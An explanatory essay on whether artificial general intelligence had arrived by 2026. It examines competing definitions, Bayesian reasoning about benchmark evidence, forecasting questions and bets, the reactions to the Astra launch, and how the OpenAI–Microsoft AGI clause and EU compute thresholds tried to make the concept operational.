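In *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, published in Catholic World Report, Edward Feser accuses Chen and colleagues of assuming what they set out to prove. He says they first have to explain what it would be for AI to have intelligence, and then how anyone could know that it did.

The charge of begging the question is fair if intelligence is more than an ability to do tasks. Chen and colleagues begin with a definition in terms of tasks, so evidence that models do the tasks leads easily to their conclusion. Someone who thinks intelligence also requires understanding would want a separate argument that the models understand what they are doing. If "general intelligence" just means a broad ability to do cognitive tasks, they haven't begged the question, because it takes evidence to find out whether models have that ability. But then they have shown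 less than many readers will think.

Chen and colleagues don't always stick to their definition either. Some critics say that general intelligence requires a body, which Chen and colleagues call a bias in favour of humans. But Daniel Story points out on Daily Nous that their own definition is about matching humans, and controlling a body is one of the things human minds do.

Another commenter, Will Conner, thinks it plausible that a generally intelligent system must be able to form new goals and pursue them. Chen and colleagues accept that language models don't form independent goals or start acting unprompted, but they compare the models to the Oracle of Delphi, which could be wise even if it spoke only when asked a question. The comparison works for their definition of AGI but not for the one in OpenAI's charter, which requires autonomy. Under the charter's definition, their concession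 counts against the claim that AGI had arrived.

In *Turing cycles*, the philosopher P. D. Magnus writes that his bigger problem is with the question, because human-level intelligence is a "complicated grab bag of abilities" and not one thing, so the answer may be yes in one sense and no in another. He also complains that "AGI" makes people think of superintelligence or film robots, even though Chen and colleagues distinguish general intelligence from superintelligence. They acknowledge the view that general intelligence doesn't exist even in humans, but set it aside as too far removed from most discussion of AI.

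Magnus's doubt affects the inference as well as the wording. An explanation has to lead us to expect some things and not others, so "This model is generally intelligent" is a useful explanation only if people have said which abilities to expect. A single factor accounts for most of the differences between current models' benchmark scores, which suggests that their abilities are more closely related than they might be. But this doesn't show that the factor is what people mean by general intelligence.

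### The dispute in numbers

Bayes's theorem, a rule for revising beliefs in light of new evidence, makes it easier to see where the two sides disagree. Let G be the hypothesis that a model has general ability, and let R be the rival hypothesis that its training gave it many separate skills and shortcuts that fall well short of general ability. Let E be the evidence, such as high scores on a wide range of exams. If G and R are the only possibilities, then

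P(G | E) = P(E | G) × P(G) / [P(E | G) × P(G) + P(E | R) × P(R)]

P(G) is how strongly someone believed in general ability before seeing the evidence, and P(G | E) is how strongly she should believe in it afterwards. P(E | G) and P(E | R) are how likely the evidence is under each hypothesis.

Suppose she starts out undecided, at 50%, and thinks the evidence 90% likely if the model has general ability. If the rival hypothesis makes the evidence only 30% likely, then

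P(G | E) = (0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.75

If the rival makes the evidence 80% likely, the result is 0.45 / 0.85, or about 53%. The model has done the same things in both cases, but the first result gives her a fairly good reason to believe in general ability, while the second barely changes her confidence.

Her starting point matters too:

| Belief in G before the evidence | After, if R makes it 30% likely | After, if R makes it 80% likely |
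|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25% | 11% |
| 50% | 75% | 53% |
| 90% | 96% | 91% |

Nobody has measured these probabilities, but they help to show where the disagreement lies. Vannacci thinks the known mechanism is enough to explain the behaviour, so he would presumably say the evidence is about as likely under R as under G and should hardly change anyone's mind. The same reasoning applies to Maudlin's point about people. Suppose a person does well in a supervised exam, and the chance of her doing so without understanding the subject is only 1%. Someone who was 50% sure beforehand that she understood it should now be about 99% sure. The rule is the same for machines, but the rival explanations of a person's success are much weaker.

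Further successes may also add little evidence. Suppose a first exam has raised someone's belief from 50% to 75%, and the model then passes a second. If the rival hypothesis again made success only 30% likely, her belief should rise to 90%. But the practice that explains the first success may also explain the second. If the rival makes the second success 90% likely once the model has passed the first, her belief should stay at 75%. In that case, a hundred similar exams could provide little more evidence than one.

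Failures can matter more than further successes. Suppose she is 75% confident that the model has general ability, and then learns that it has failed an easy task. If that failure was 10% likely under general ability and 70% likely under the rival explanation, her confidence should fall to 30%.

The calculation compares only G and R, so it can favor one of them even when neither is true. For example, a model might have a broad ability that works only on short tasks in text. This hypothesis could explain the exam results as well as general ability does, and could also explain failures at longer work.

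### Evidence that would separate the hypotheses

More fluent conversation and more high exam scores wouldn't settle much, because both hypotheses predict them. People need tests where the predictions differ, and they should write the predictions down beforehand so that neither side can adjust them to fit the result.

One test of this kind has already happened. A contributor to the discussion on Leiter Reports argued that language models can fill in gaps between things they have seen but can't go beyond them. He wrote that there was no evidence that they could produce original proofs, and no reason to expect any. OpenAI's internal model produced its Navier–Stokes proof later that year, which is strong evidence against his version of the rival hypothesis. The proof doesn't rule out a narrower version, that models have become exceptionally good at mathematics because developers can train them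 on problems whose answers a computer can check. To test that, people would have to give models work that nobody can check quickly, such as running a project for several months.

Testers can also alter familiar problems, since a system that has memorised a solution may give the old answer. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which older language models failed after trivial changes to standard puzzles about what other people believe. Testers can check for memorisation more directly by hiding one option in a multiple-choice question and asking the model to supply it. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reports that leading commercial models can fill in missing options from MMLU exam questions far more often than by chance. High scores on those questions are therefore weak evidence of general ability.

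Some failures come from missing information instead of missing ability. Brian Leiter, the legal philosopher who runs the blog, says that language models decide cases more like law students than like judges. He says this is because judges often have political or practical reasons that they leave out of their written opinions, so the models never learn about them. Another contributor replied that this would make the models ignorant, not unintelligent. Researchers could test this by giving a model the missing background, such as interviews in which judges describe how they reach decisions. If its predictions of new rulings improved as much as a good lawyer's would, the problem was probably ignorance. If they barely improved, that would favour the rival hypothesis.

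Interpretability researchers could also check whether any mechanisms a model uses across subjects keep working on unfamiliar tasks, as we would expect if the model had general ability. Asking the model how it reached an answer is no substitute for this test. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) points out that a language model responds to such questions with reasons that would justify the answer, not with a record of the process that produced it. People do much the same when they explain a decision, giving reasons without reporting what their neurons did.

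## What a date for AGI means

Serious people have placed the arrival of AGI in 2023, 2025 and 2026, and others say it hasn't arrived. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, reports several of these views. 卜, in *OpenAI总裁：Astra是首个“在10万块GPU上训练的模型*, quotes Greg Brockman, who thought OpenAI's last model, Astra or the next one would cross most people's threshold for AGI.

| Who | When AGI arrived | Criterion | Source |
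|---|---|---|---|
| Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig | By 2023 | Models could do things that nobody had directly trained them to do | Musser |
| Tyler Cowen | April 16, 2025 | He knew it when he saw it | Marginal Revolution |
| Chen and colleagues | By February 2026 | Ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a person can do | Their comment in *Nature* |
| Jensen Huang | By September 2026 | None given | 吴 |
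| Greg Brockman | 2026, give or take a model | Most people's threshold | 卜 |
| Sam Altman | Not quite by August 2026, but expected by the end of the year | A system he would be willing to call AGI | Huxiu |
| Gary Marcus | Not by September 2026 | Success at open-ended tasks in the real world | Marcus |
| Joscha Bach | Not by September 2026 | Learning and reasoning better than people do, from much less reading | Musser |
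| Ben Goertzel | Not by September 2026 | A creative spark | Musser |
| Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor | No date | No level of capability has special significance | AI Snake Oil |

Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, can give such an early date because he requires only generality, which he treats as separate from level of ability. He counts the first large language models as general even though they were barely articulate, unlike a pocket calculator, which is superhuman only at arithmetic. He argues that predicting the next word takes so much knowledge of the world that a model that masters language can attempt an open-ended range of tasks. In people, language is a distinct faculty, and someone who loses it through brain damage may still play chess or do mathematics. He says language models have no such clean division between language and other abilities.

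Bach, who helped found the field of AGI research, could accept all of this and still say that AGI hasn't arrived. He objects that current models have to train on the whole internet and use vast computing power to answer even simple questions.

### From a gap between lines to a gap between dates

Some people agree on a scale and disagree only about where on it AGI begins. Suppose the best system's score is S₀ today and rises by r points a year. It will reach a line at L in (L − S₀)/r years. If two people draw their lines at L₁ and L₂, their dates differ by

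t₂ − t₁ = (L₂ − L₁) / r

The starting score cancels out, leaving only the width of the disagreement and the rate of progress.

Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the best score on its Capabilities Index had been rising about 14 points a year. At that rate, someone who sets the threshold for AGI at 160 and someone who sets it at 167 will give dates half a year apart. On a measure that rose by only one point a year, the same seven-point difference would put their dates seven years apart.

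When progress speeds up, people who disagree about how capable an AGI must be will predict closer dates, even if they disagree about capability as much as before. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) describes an investigation of Anthropic by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR combined many test results into a single score and found that it had risen about 15 points a year until around October 2025 and about 29 a year since. A seven-point disagreement on that scale therefore corresponded to nearly six months before the change and about three months after it. Under other assumptions about how hard the tests were, METR estimated that progress had sped up by between 1.1 and 2.9 times, so seven points could now represent anywhere from two to five months.

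Past progress can be extrapolated to a date for AGI only if the measure has been rising. GPT-5 came out 29 months after GPT-4, and its AGI Score was 57 to GPT-4's 27, a gain of about one point a month. At that pace, a model would reach a threshold of 90 about ten months before one of 100. But both models scored zero for storing new memories. Anyone who considered that ability essential to AGI had no rate of progress to extrapolate, and could conclude only that the date depended on a breakthrough nobody had yet made.

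Claims about how much progress has been made toward AGI need the same care. According to Huxiu, Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said around the time of Astra's launch that the company had covered 80% of the distance to AGI. At a steady pace, the last 20% would take until about the spring of 2029 if progress is measured from OpenAI's start in December 2015, or until the summer of 2027 if it is measured from ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

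The formula also needs a shared scale. Agüera y Arcas looks at the range of tasks a model can attempt, and Bach looks at how much it must read to learn them. The rate of progress on one measure doesn't show when systems will satisfy the other.

### Questions that somebody can mark

Forecasters need questions that somebody can eventually mark right or wrong, so they replace AGI with observable events. In the best-known example, the Metaculus question *When will the first general AI system be devised*, Barnett (2020) asked for the date when someone would publicly announce a system that met a list of conditions. A copy with the same title on Manifold, a prediction market, gives the full list.

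The system must pass a two-hour Turing test in which judges can send text, pictures and audio and try hard to identify it as a machine. GPT-4.5's success in 2025 wouldn't count, because those conversations were text-only and lasted five minutes. The system must also control a robot to assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or something equivalent, from instructions that a person could read. It must average at least 90% on a large collection of exam questions, with at least 75% in every subject, and solve at least 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems with its first answer. One integrated system has to do all of this, so its developers can't just combine separate systems for the exams and the robot. It should be able to, for example, report its progress on the car.

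The question was still open in March 2026. Models that can prove new theorems could probably meet the exam and programming conditions without much difficulty, so the likely obstacles are the long conversation and the model car.

The question can resolve in three ways. Someone can demonstrate a system that does everything on the list, or the developers can make a "confident credible statement" that their system could. Otherwise, Barnett and two experts of his choosing can settle it by majority vote. Announcing AGI wouldn't be enough for the second route, because the statement has to be about the conditions on the list. The official date would be the day someone first publicly described the system and its capabilities, even if the judgement came much later.

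This gives forecasters a definite question, and their answers have changed a good deal. The median forecast on Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) was April 2030 when the question had 1,499 forecasters, and half of the forecast fell between October 2026 and April 2038. By October 2025 the median had moved to October 2033. In March 2026, Longterm Wiki recorded it as September 2032.

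A related question about "weakly general" AI had a median of August 2027 in October 2025, six years earlier than the main question's median at the time. *Metacalculus Bet Update* (Blockchain.News, 2026) reports that Ethan Mollick thought AI had met three of the related question's four conditions by February 2026, leaving only the one that involves a classic Atari game. The two questions use different tests, so anyone who quotes either median as "the date forecasters expect AGI" is also choosing which tests define AGI.

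The clear conditions also fit the idea of AGI poorly. A system that could do every desk job but couldn't build the car would fail, although Morris and colleagues and Hendrycks and colleagues leave physical skills out of their definitions. A system could also meet every condition and still be unable to remember the car the next day. On Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, the probability that the system that resolves the Metaculus question won't really be AGI was 76%, but this is weak evidence because only seven people had traded. The market's resolution also depends on whether its creator feels comfortable calling the system AGI, which brings back the personal judgement that Barnett's list was meant to avoid.

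### Ten tasks and a bet

On December 30, 2024, Marcus and Brundage bet on whether AI would be able to do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. Marcus will give $2,000 to charity if it can, and Brundage will give $20,000 if it can't. They left out robotics and chose tasks that range from what ordinary adults can do to the limits of the most talented people. Most of the task descriptions contain at least one word that a judge would have to interpret.

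| Task | What the judges would have to settle |
|---|---|
| Watch a new film, know when to laugh, and summarise it without spoilers | Which moments are funny |
| Read a new novel and reliably answer questions about it | How many mistakes are too many |
| Write engaging short biographies and obituaries without made-up facts | Whether they match those in the *New York Times*, a standard added later |
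| Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours | How many games "almost any" covers |
| Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | Who has to find them persuasive |
| Reliably write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert | How to establish that there are no bugs |
| Write Pulitzer-calibre books with little or no human help | Literary merit, and how much help is "little" |
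| Write Oscar-calibre screenplays on the same terms | The same |
| Make Nobel-calibre discoveries on the same terms | Whether a famous proof in mathematics counts |
| Turn arbitrary published proofs into a form that a computer can check | Which proofs are fair to set |

After a mathematician raised concerns about the last task, Marcus and Brundage softened it. The proofs should cite only results that are already in libraries of formal mathematics or that need limited further reading, and the AI must succeed on 20 out of 20 papers from different areas.

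Other clauses in the bet address problems that any test of AGI faces. Ten separate systems can't split the tasks between them, but developers may tailor a system to a task within reason. The suggested limit is about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort per task. The criterion is technical feasibility, so a task can count even if nobody has attempted it. This makes the bet fairer but harder to judge, because the judges may have to decide what a system would have done. They have broad discretion and can take months to decide.

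On the day OpenAI released Astra, Marcus wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten tasks. He is a party to the bet, and the judges have until after 2027 to decide. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof is a serious candidate for the ninth task, if the judges accept mathematics. Astra's work formalising that proof is relevant to the tenth, and its results on ARC-AGI-3 are relevant to the fourth, although those games are much smaller than most video games. An early forecast by 54 people in Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning, but it predates these results.

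Marcus and Brundage treat eight successes as evidence of generality, not as a definition of AGI. Others have defined AGI as passing a particular test. *2025 in AI predictions* records that the programmer Victor Taelin offered to bet that his company would have AGI by the end of 2025. He defined AGI as an algorithm that could prove theorems in a proof assistant as competently as he could. His prediction proved false. The leading models of 2026 would probably meet his definition, but hardly anyone would use it to date the arrival of AGI.

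### Sixty-nine years between two wordings

Surveys have the same difficulty, even when nobody has to score the answers. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. They asked some when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the combined forecast gave even odds by 2047. They asked others when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply, which they called full automation of labour, and the combined forecast gave even odds by 2116.

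These dates are in the wrong order. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that were better at every task should also be better in every occupation, and the occupation milestone should come no later than the task milestone. Perhaps people who read "occupation" pictured a surgeon or a judge, while people who read "task" pictured something smaller. The forecasts are now mostly of historical interest, but the 69-year gap between the two wordings is a good reason to check how a question was worded before quoting a forecast.

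The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses narrower milestones. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines an Automated Coder as AI that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using for software engineering. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues focus on a later milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher, which a company reaches when AI systems doing research without humans would be worth more to it than the world's best human researchers working without AI. They all think this will likely happen in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down, and they give a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

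Their biggest reason was METR's investigation of Anthropic. METR estimated that progress was running at about 1.9 times its earlier rate, and made what it called a very uncertain guess that AI was responsible for around 80% of the increase. That implies an AI-driven speed-up of about 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 1.7.

Lifland and colleagues then forecast the Superhuman AI Researcher in several ways. One version of their main model gave a median of February 2027. Extending the trend in AI systems' research judgement gave July or September, and extending employees' reports of how much AI helps them gave mid-2028. The milestone is the same each time, so the spread of more than a year comes entirely from differences in data and in assumptions about progress. More evidence can narrow that kind of spread, but not the disagreement between Agüera y Arcas and Bach.

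Even this milestone isn't quite observable, since no company will face a choice between having only AIs and only humans. Outsiders would have to infer a company's preference from its hiring, its spending and what its managers say. But they would at least know whose work the claim is about and what the comparison is.

### How economists date recessions

Economists regularly date recessions, a concept nearly as vague as AGI. A committee at the National Bureau of Economic Research, a private organisation, decides when recessions in the United States begin and end. It defines a recession as a significant decline in economic activity that spreads across the economy and lasts more than a few months. In December 2008 the committee announced that a recession had begun a year earlier, and in September 2010 it announced that the recession had ended in June 2009.

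Newspapers often use a simpler rule, two consecutive quarters of falling output. Early figures for 2022 met that rule, but the committee didn't declare a recession, and employment was growing strongly at the time. The committee did declare a recession in 2020, even though it lasted only two months, because the downturn was so deep and widespread. People accept these decisions partly because the committee has a long record, and partly because they broadly agree on what a recession is.

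A committee could date AGI in the same way, after the fact and with discretion, and the third route in Barnett's question provides for a small one. Its job would be harder than dating a recession, because economic activity has a peak to look for, while capability scores mostly just rise. An AGI committee would first have to choose a level of capability, and waiting for more data wouldn't settle which level to choose. Hindsight would help with the rest of the work, such as finding out whether a model that looked impressive in September could really do the jobs people gave it.

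### Whether disagreement means that AGI is near

*Disagreement on AGI Suggests It's Near*, a post on an online forum, concludes that people argue so much about whether AGI has arrived because it is very close. The post compares this to planning a trip to New York. People who are far away easily agree that they need tickets to New York, but as they get closer, they start to disagree about whether they meant the state or the city, Brooklyn or Broadway, and about which show to see.

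A reader replied that people also disagree heavily about what the Second Coming will look like, and that this doesn't make it imminent. Another defended the post with Bayes's theorem. Let A be the hypothesis that AGI has arrived in roughly the average sense of the word, and let C be widespread disagreement about whether it has. Then

P(A | C) = 1 / (1 + V × (1 − P(A)) / P(A)), where V = P(C | not A) / P(C | A)

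V is the probability of the disagreement if AGI hasn't arrived, divided by its probability if AGI has. Suppose someone starts out 20% confident that AGI has arrived. If V is 0.1, the disagreement should raise her confidence to 71%, but if V is 0.8, it should raise it only to 24%. The opposite view in Huxiu, that the dispute shows AGI hasn't arrived, implies that V is above 1. If V were 2, her confidence should fall to 11%.

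The vagueness of "AGI" pushes V towards 1, because a vague word causes arguments before the event as well as after it. The reader who defended the post assumes instead that vagueness makes V small. The record also suggests that V is closer to 1. People argued over GPT-4 in 2023, o3 in 2025 and Astra in 2026. If AGI arrived only with Astra, people had already disagreed for at least three years without it, so disagreement is a poor signal. If it arrived with GPT-4, the recent arguments aren't a sign that it is approaching.

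Some of the disagreement also has little to do with the models' abilities. TechRadar's *Jensen Huang once again declares that ‘AGI has arrived’* suggests that Huang made the statement to sell Nvidia's next chips. He would have that motive whether or not AGI was close.

Dividing the width of the disputed range by the rate of progress suggests a better reading. People will argue for as long as the best systems are between the lowest and highest thresholds for AGI that anyone takes seriously. If those thresholds were 70 points apart on Epoch AI's index and systems improved by 14 points a year, the argument would last five years, and hearing it wouldn't tell anyone whether it was in its first year or its last. Nobody argued in 2015 about whether a spam filter was AGI, so the dispute is fair evidence that AI has passed somebody's threshold since then. It is much weaker evidence about the more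 demanding thresholds. One reader of the forum post reserves the word for AIs that build Dyson spheres, structures that would surround a star to collect its energy, and pointed out that other people's disagreement is no reason to expect one soon.

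## Public declarations, contracts and safety rules

A great deal sometimes depends on whether AGI has arrived. Until April 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI had a contract under which its arrival would have changed their rights and payments. Governments and AI companies also have safety rules that take effect when a model passes a threshold. Someone has to decide whether such conditions have been met, even if the evidence doesn't settle the question.

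### Eight days in September

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. Greg Brockman told reporters that it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). He thought OpenAI had reached that point, but Constantin reports that he left readers to decide for themselves. Siegler quotes an account in which Brockman, asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, replied that the term no longer had a contractual trigger and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that he ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era".

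In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, Brockman called AGI a "blurry thing". He said OpenAI had originally expected it to arrive at a point everyone would agree on, and that this hadn't happened. The company was more cautious than Brockman. Its official account posted benchmark results without using the term AGI, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026).

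ARC Prize published its own results the day Astra launched. In OpenAI's announcement, the foundation's Greg Kamradt called Astra the best model it had ever tested. But ARC Prize wrote that it was "not claiming that it is AGI". It noted that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world. It also thinks a future AGI should be able to solve them with the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%.

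Marcus wrote the same day that the key question, still unanswered, was how robust Astra's abilities were. He complained that enthusiasts but not sceptics had got an early look at the model. He expected Astra to do best where answers are easy to verify, and to have many problems with open-ended work.

Two days later Chase Lochmiller, whose company built OpenAI's data centre campus in Abilene, Texas, called the town "the birthplace of AGI". Nvidia's Jensen Huang replied on September 6 that "AGI has arrived". Nvidia had sold OpenAI the chips and, according to The Next Web, had also invested $30 billion in the company in February. On the day of Huang's post, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay in which he called for extreme caution and predicted that voluntary slowdowns would become common.

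Huang didn't define AGI. In March he had accepted a definition from the podcaster Lex Fridman: an AI that could start a technology company and build it to a value of $1 billion. Huang thought AI had already reached that point, and noted that Fridman hadn't said the company must stay that valuable, according to Fortune (2026). On an earnings call shortly before Astra's launch, he had called the AGI milestone senseless, according to TechSpot (2026). Marcus answered Huang's September post within hours. He said that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions" and was attempting "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat", as Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* reports.

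On September 7 Information Age published replies from two Australian specialists. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, said he was very confident that people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. Rebecca Johnson, who works on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, didn't believe that Astra had achieved AGI, because nobody had a definition or a measure stable enough to judge it by. Her reason better supports the conclusion that nobody can tell whether Astra is AGI than the conclusion that it isn't.

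On September 10, the AGI Society, which has a conference and a journal on AGI, compared Astra's results with the tests researchers had proposed from Turing's onward. One of these, the Lovelace Test, requires a machine to create something its designers can't explain by how they designed it. Another requires it to make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen. For Turing's test and the Lovelace Test, the AGI Society had to rely on evidence from earlier GPT models. It added that nobody had directly tested Astra on some of the abilities proposed as parts of general intelligence, and that no test for AGI is generally accepted.

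### Facts, measurement and the word

Some of these disagreements are about facts. *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Huang first wrote that OpenAI had trained Astra on 300,000 chips, then deleted the post and wrote 100,000. TNW reports that OpenAI's launch page gave Astra's hallucination rate (how often it makes things up) as 4.2%, then 2%, then 4.2% again. Anyone with the right records could settle both questions. People can also test Walsh's prediction by looking for tasks that a child can do and Astra can't.

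Others accept the same results but disagree about what they measure. Brockman emphasized Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3. Walsh replied that the games test only how well a system reasons and adapts in new situations, which is one part of human intelligence. Johnson said that a high score shows strong performance on that benchmark but can't by itself show that a system belongs in a different category of intelligence. Marcus and two colleagues similarly complain in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that people who announce AGI confuse high scores with flexibility in the real world.

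More openness would help with some disputes over measurement. When OpenAI released a large batch of new mathematical results in October, Marcus (2026) wrote in *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao* that the system behind them might be a real step towards AGI, or might be a clever use of proof-checking software and artificial training data with no generality. He couldn't tell which, because OpenAI hadn't explained its procedure or said how often the system failed. With that information, he and OpenAI might have agreed on what the proofs showed.

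Even with all the facts, people would still disagree about what "AGI" means. Forrester, a research firm, looked at much the same evidence as Marcus and declared that AGI was here but "barely competent". In August 2025 it had defined AGI as software that can act autonomously in pursuit of goals across domains by learning new skills, collaborating, and building software tools. If Walsh found his childish task, Forrester could accept the finding and still call Astra an AGI under that definition.

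Forrester deserves credit for publishing its criteria a year in advance, but it applies them loosely. The first of its four stages requires only that a system work effectively in a specific domain under close supervision, which is hard to reconcile with acting autonomously across domains. Forrester itself says that Astra barely meets the threshold on only two of the three abilities. It also presents Astra's 62.7% score and the software libraries Astra wrote during play as if they came from the same test, but ARC Prize saw Astra write those libraries in a separate harness that let it run code.

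People also disagree about what counts as memory. Brockman told Stratechery that as long as a system can learn and adapt, it is a detail whether it remembers things in its network or in notes it writes to itself. Hendrycks and colleagues would count at least some uses of such notes as workarounds for a missing ability. They and Brockman could watch the same model consult the same notes and disagree about whether it had remembered anything.

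Johnson objects to both of OpenAI's definitions. She says the charter's phrase "economically valuable work" includes a value judgement, because what counts as valuable depends on wages, regulation and what societies choose to reward. OpenAI has also described AGI as AI that is "generally smarter than humans", which Johnson says doesn't specify which humans, at which tasks, or with what tools. Sam Altman himself has called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term".

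### Saying so and making it so

Brockman and Huang presented AGI as something that had happened. People can also use words to make something happen. In *How to Do Things with Words* (1962), the philosopher J. L. Austin gave the example of a woman who smashes a bottle against a ship and says "I name this ship the *Queen Elizabeth*". She is giving the ship its name rather than reporting it, and she can do so because the owners chose her for the job. Austin also imagined a man who gets to the ship first and says he names it the *Mr Stalin*. He uses the right form of words, but the ship doesn't get that name because he wasn't chosen to name it.

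John Searle pointed out in the 1970s that an umpire's call is both a report and a ruling. When an umpire calls a baseball runner out, she reports what happened at the base, and she may be mistaken. But unless someone overturns the call, the runner is out for the purposes of the game. Searle thought institutions need such rulings so that arguments can end.

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart explained in *The Concept of Law* (1961) that an official's word can be final without being infallible. The rules of a game define what counts as a goal, and a scorer who ignores them is doing her job badly even if nobody can overrule her. If the only rule were that a goal is whatever the scorer says it is, people would be playing a different game, which Hart called "scorer's discretion".

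Huang was in much the same position as Austin's man with the bottle, because no regulator certifies AGI and nobody had appointed him to decide. His post was therefore a report, which needs evidence. Brockman declined to make a formal declaration when he had the chance, so his hedged remarks were also a report. If either man had held the authority to declare AGI under some agreement, the same words could have moved billions of dollars without changing what Astra could do.

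### The clause that gave AGI a price

For several years, OpenAI had a designated body to decide whether it had attained AGI. Willison (2026) recounts in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* that when Microsoft invested in 2019, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to the company. OpenAI later explained that its own board would determine when it had attained AGI, as defined in its charter. Microsoft's licence wouldn't cover such a system.

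OpenAI's charter defined AGI, and its board decided whether a system met the definition. But OpenAI didn't say publicly what evidence the board needed before it could conclude that a system outperformed people at most economically valuable work, so the board had almost complete discretion. The board also had a stake in the decision, because OpenAI stood to gain control of its best technology by declaring AGI.

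According to documents that The Information described in December 2024, the companies agreed in 2023 that OpenAI would have AGI only once its systems had the ability to generate the maximum profits that its earliest investors could claim, about $100 billion. Accountants can add up profits, which makes this look like an operational definition, but the reported wording refers to an ability to generate them, which is a disposition. Earning the $100 billion would have demonstrated the ability, but before then somebody would have had to infer it from forecasts of sales and costs.

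Profit is also poor evidence of general intelligence. A company could earn $100 billion from a narrow product that everyone needs, and a generally intelligent system might earn nothing if its owner gave it away. Nvidia took in $96 billion of revenue in a single quarter of 2026 by selling chips. The clause's $100 billion target makes more sense as protection for Microsoft and the other early investors, who presumably wanted their money before OpenAI could cut off access to its technology. The target protects that interest whatever AGI turns out to be.

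In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft changed their agreement so that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI, according to OpenAI (2025). Microsoft would receive a share of OpenAI's revenue until the panel verified AGI. It would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until that verification or through 2030, whichever came first. Its rights to models and products would run through 2032 even if AGI arrived earlier, so Microsoft would have lost less from a declaration than before.

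A panel reduces the conflict of interest, but its members still need criteria for judging whether a system is AGI. The announcement included no test or definition, and in February 2026 the companies said only that the contractual definition hadn't changed. Experts who shared the charter's definition would still have had to decide which work is economically valuable and how much supervision a "highly autonomous" system can have. If they had disagreed, as experts did in September, a vote could have decided the matter for the contract even though the experts still disagreed.

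On April 27, 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft removed AGI from their payment terms. OpenAI will pay Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a fixed total, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft keeps its licence through 2032, but it is no longer exclusive. Willison concludes that the AGI clause is no longer in effect.

| Agreement | What would change the companies' rights | What people could observe |
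|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | OpenAI's board determining that it had AGI | The board's decision, but not whether it was right |
| 2023, as reported | Systems able to earn about $100 billion for investors | Profits already earned, but not the ability to earn the rest |
| October 2025 | An expert panel verifying OpenAI's declaration, with some rights ending on fixed dates anyway | The panel's verdict and the date |
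| April 2026 | Fixed dates and a limit on total payments | The date and the amount paid |

Each change up to October 2025 gave the companies something easier to observe than general intelligence, but they still had to infer whether it meant that AGI had arrived. In April 2026 they removed the need to know, which was a sensible solution for two companies dividing up money. As a result, when Brockman welcomed reporters to the AGI era four months later, he didn't have to convince a panel, and Microsoft lost nothing.

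### Counting operations and judging capabilities

The October 2025 agreement also included a limit that didn't depend on recognising AGI. If Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to develop AGI before OpenAI declared it, Microsoft's models would be subject to compute thresholds. Engineers can count compute, which is the amount of calculation used to train a model.

The European Union's AI Act uses a threshold of this kind. It presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, such as additions or multiplications. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that figure or learning that it will. It must also test the model for serious risks, reduce them, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

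Engineers can estimate the figure before they start training. For a standard language model,

operations ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens needs about

6 × 10¹¹ × (2 × 10¹³) = 1.2 × 10²⁵

operations, so its developer knows in advance that it will cross the line.

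The largest models pass this threshold quickly. OpenAI used more than 100,000 chips for Astra. If each did 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, which is plausible for recent chips, together they would do 10²⁰ a second and reach 10²⁵ in about 28 hours. The threshold separates models like Astra from small ones, but doesn't help distinguish one leading model from another.

Outsiders can't easily do the counting themselves. They depended on Huang for the number of chips, and he changed it by a factor of three. The Next Web points out that his final wording was ambiguous, because he mentioned a type of rack that holds 72 chips. He almost certainly didn't mean 100,000 racks, which would hold 7.2 million chips. A regulator that wants a reliable count needs access to the developer's records.

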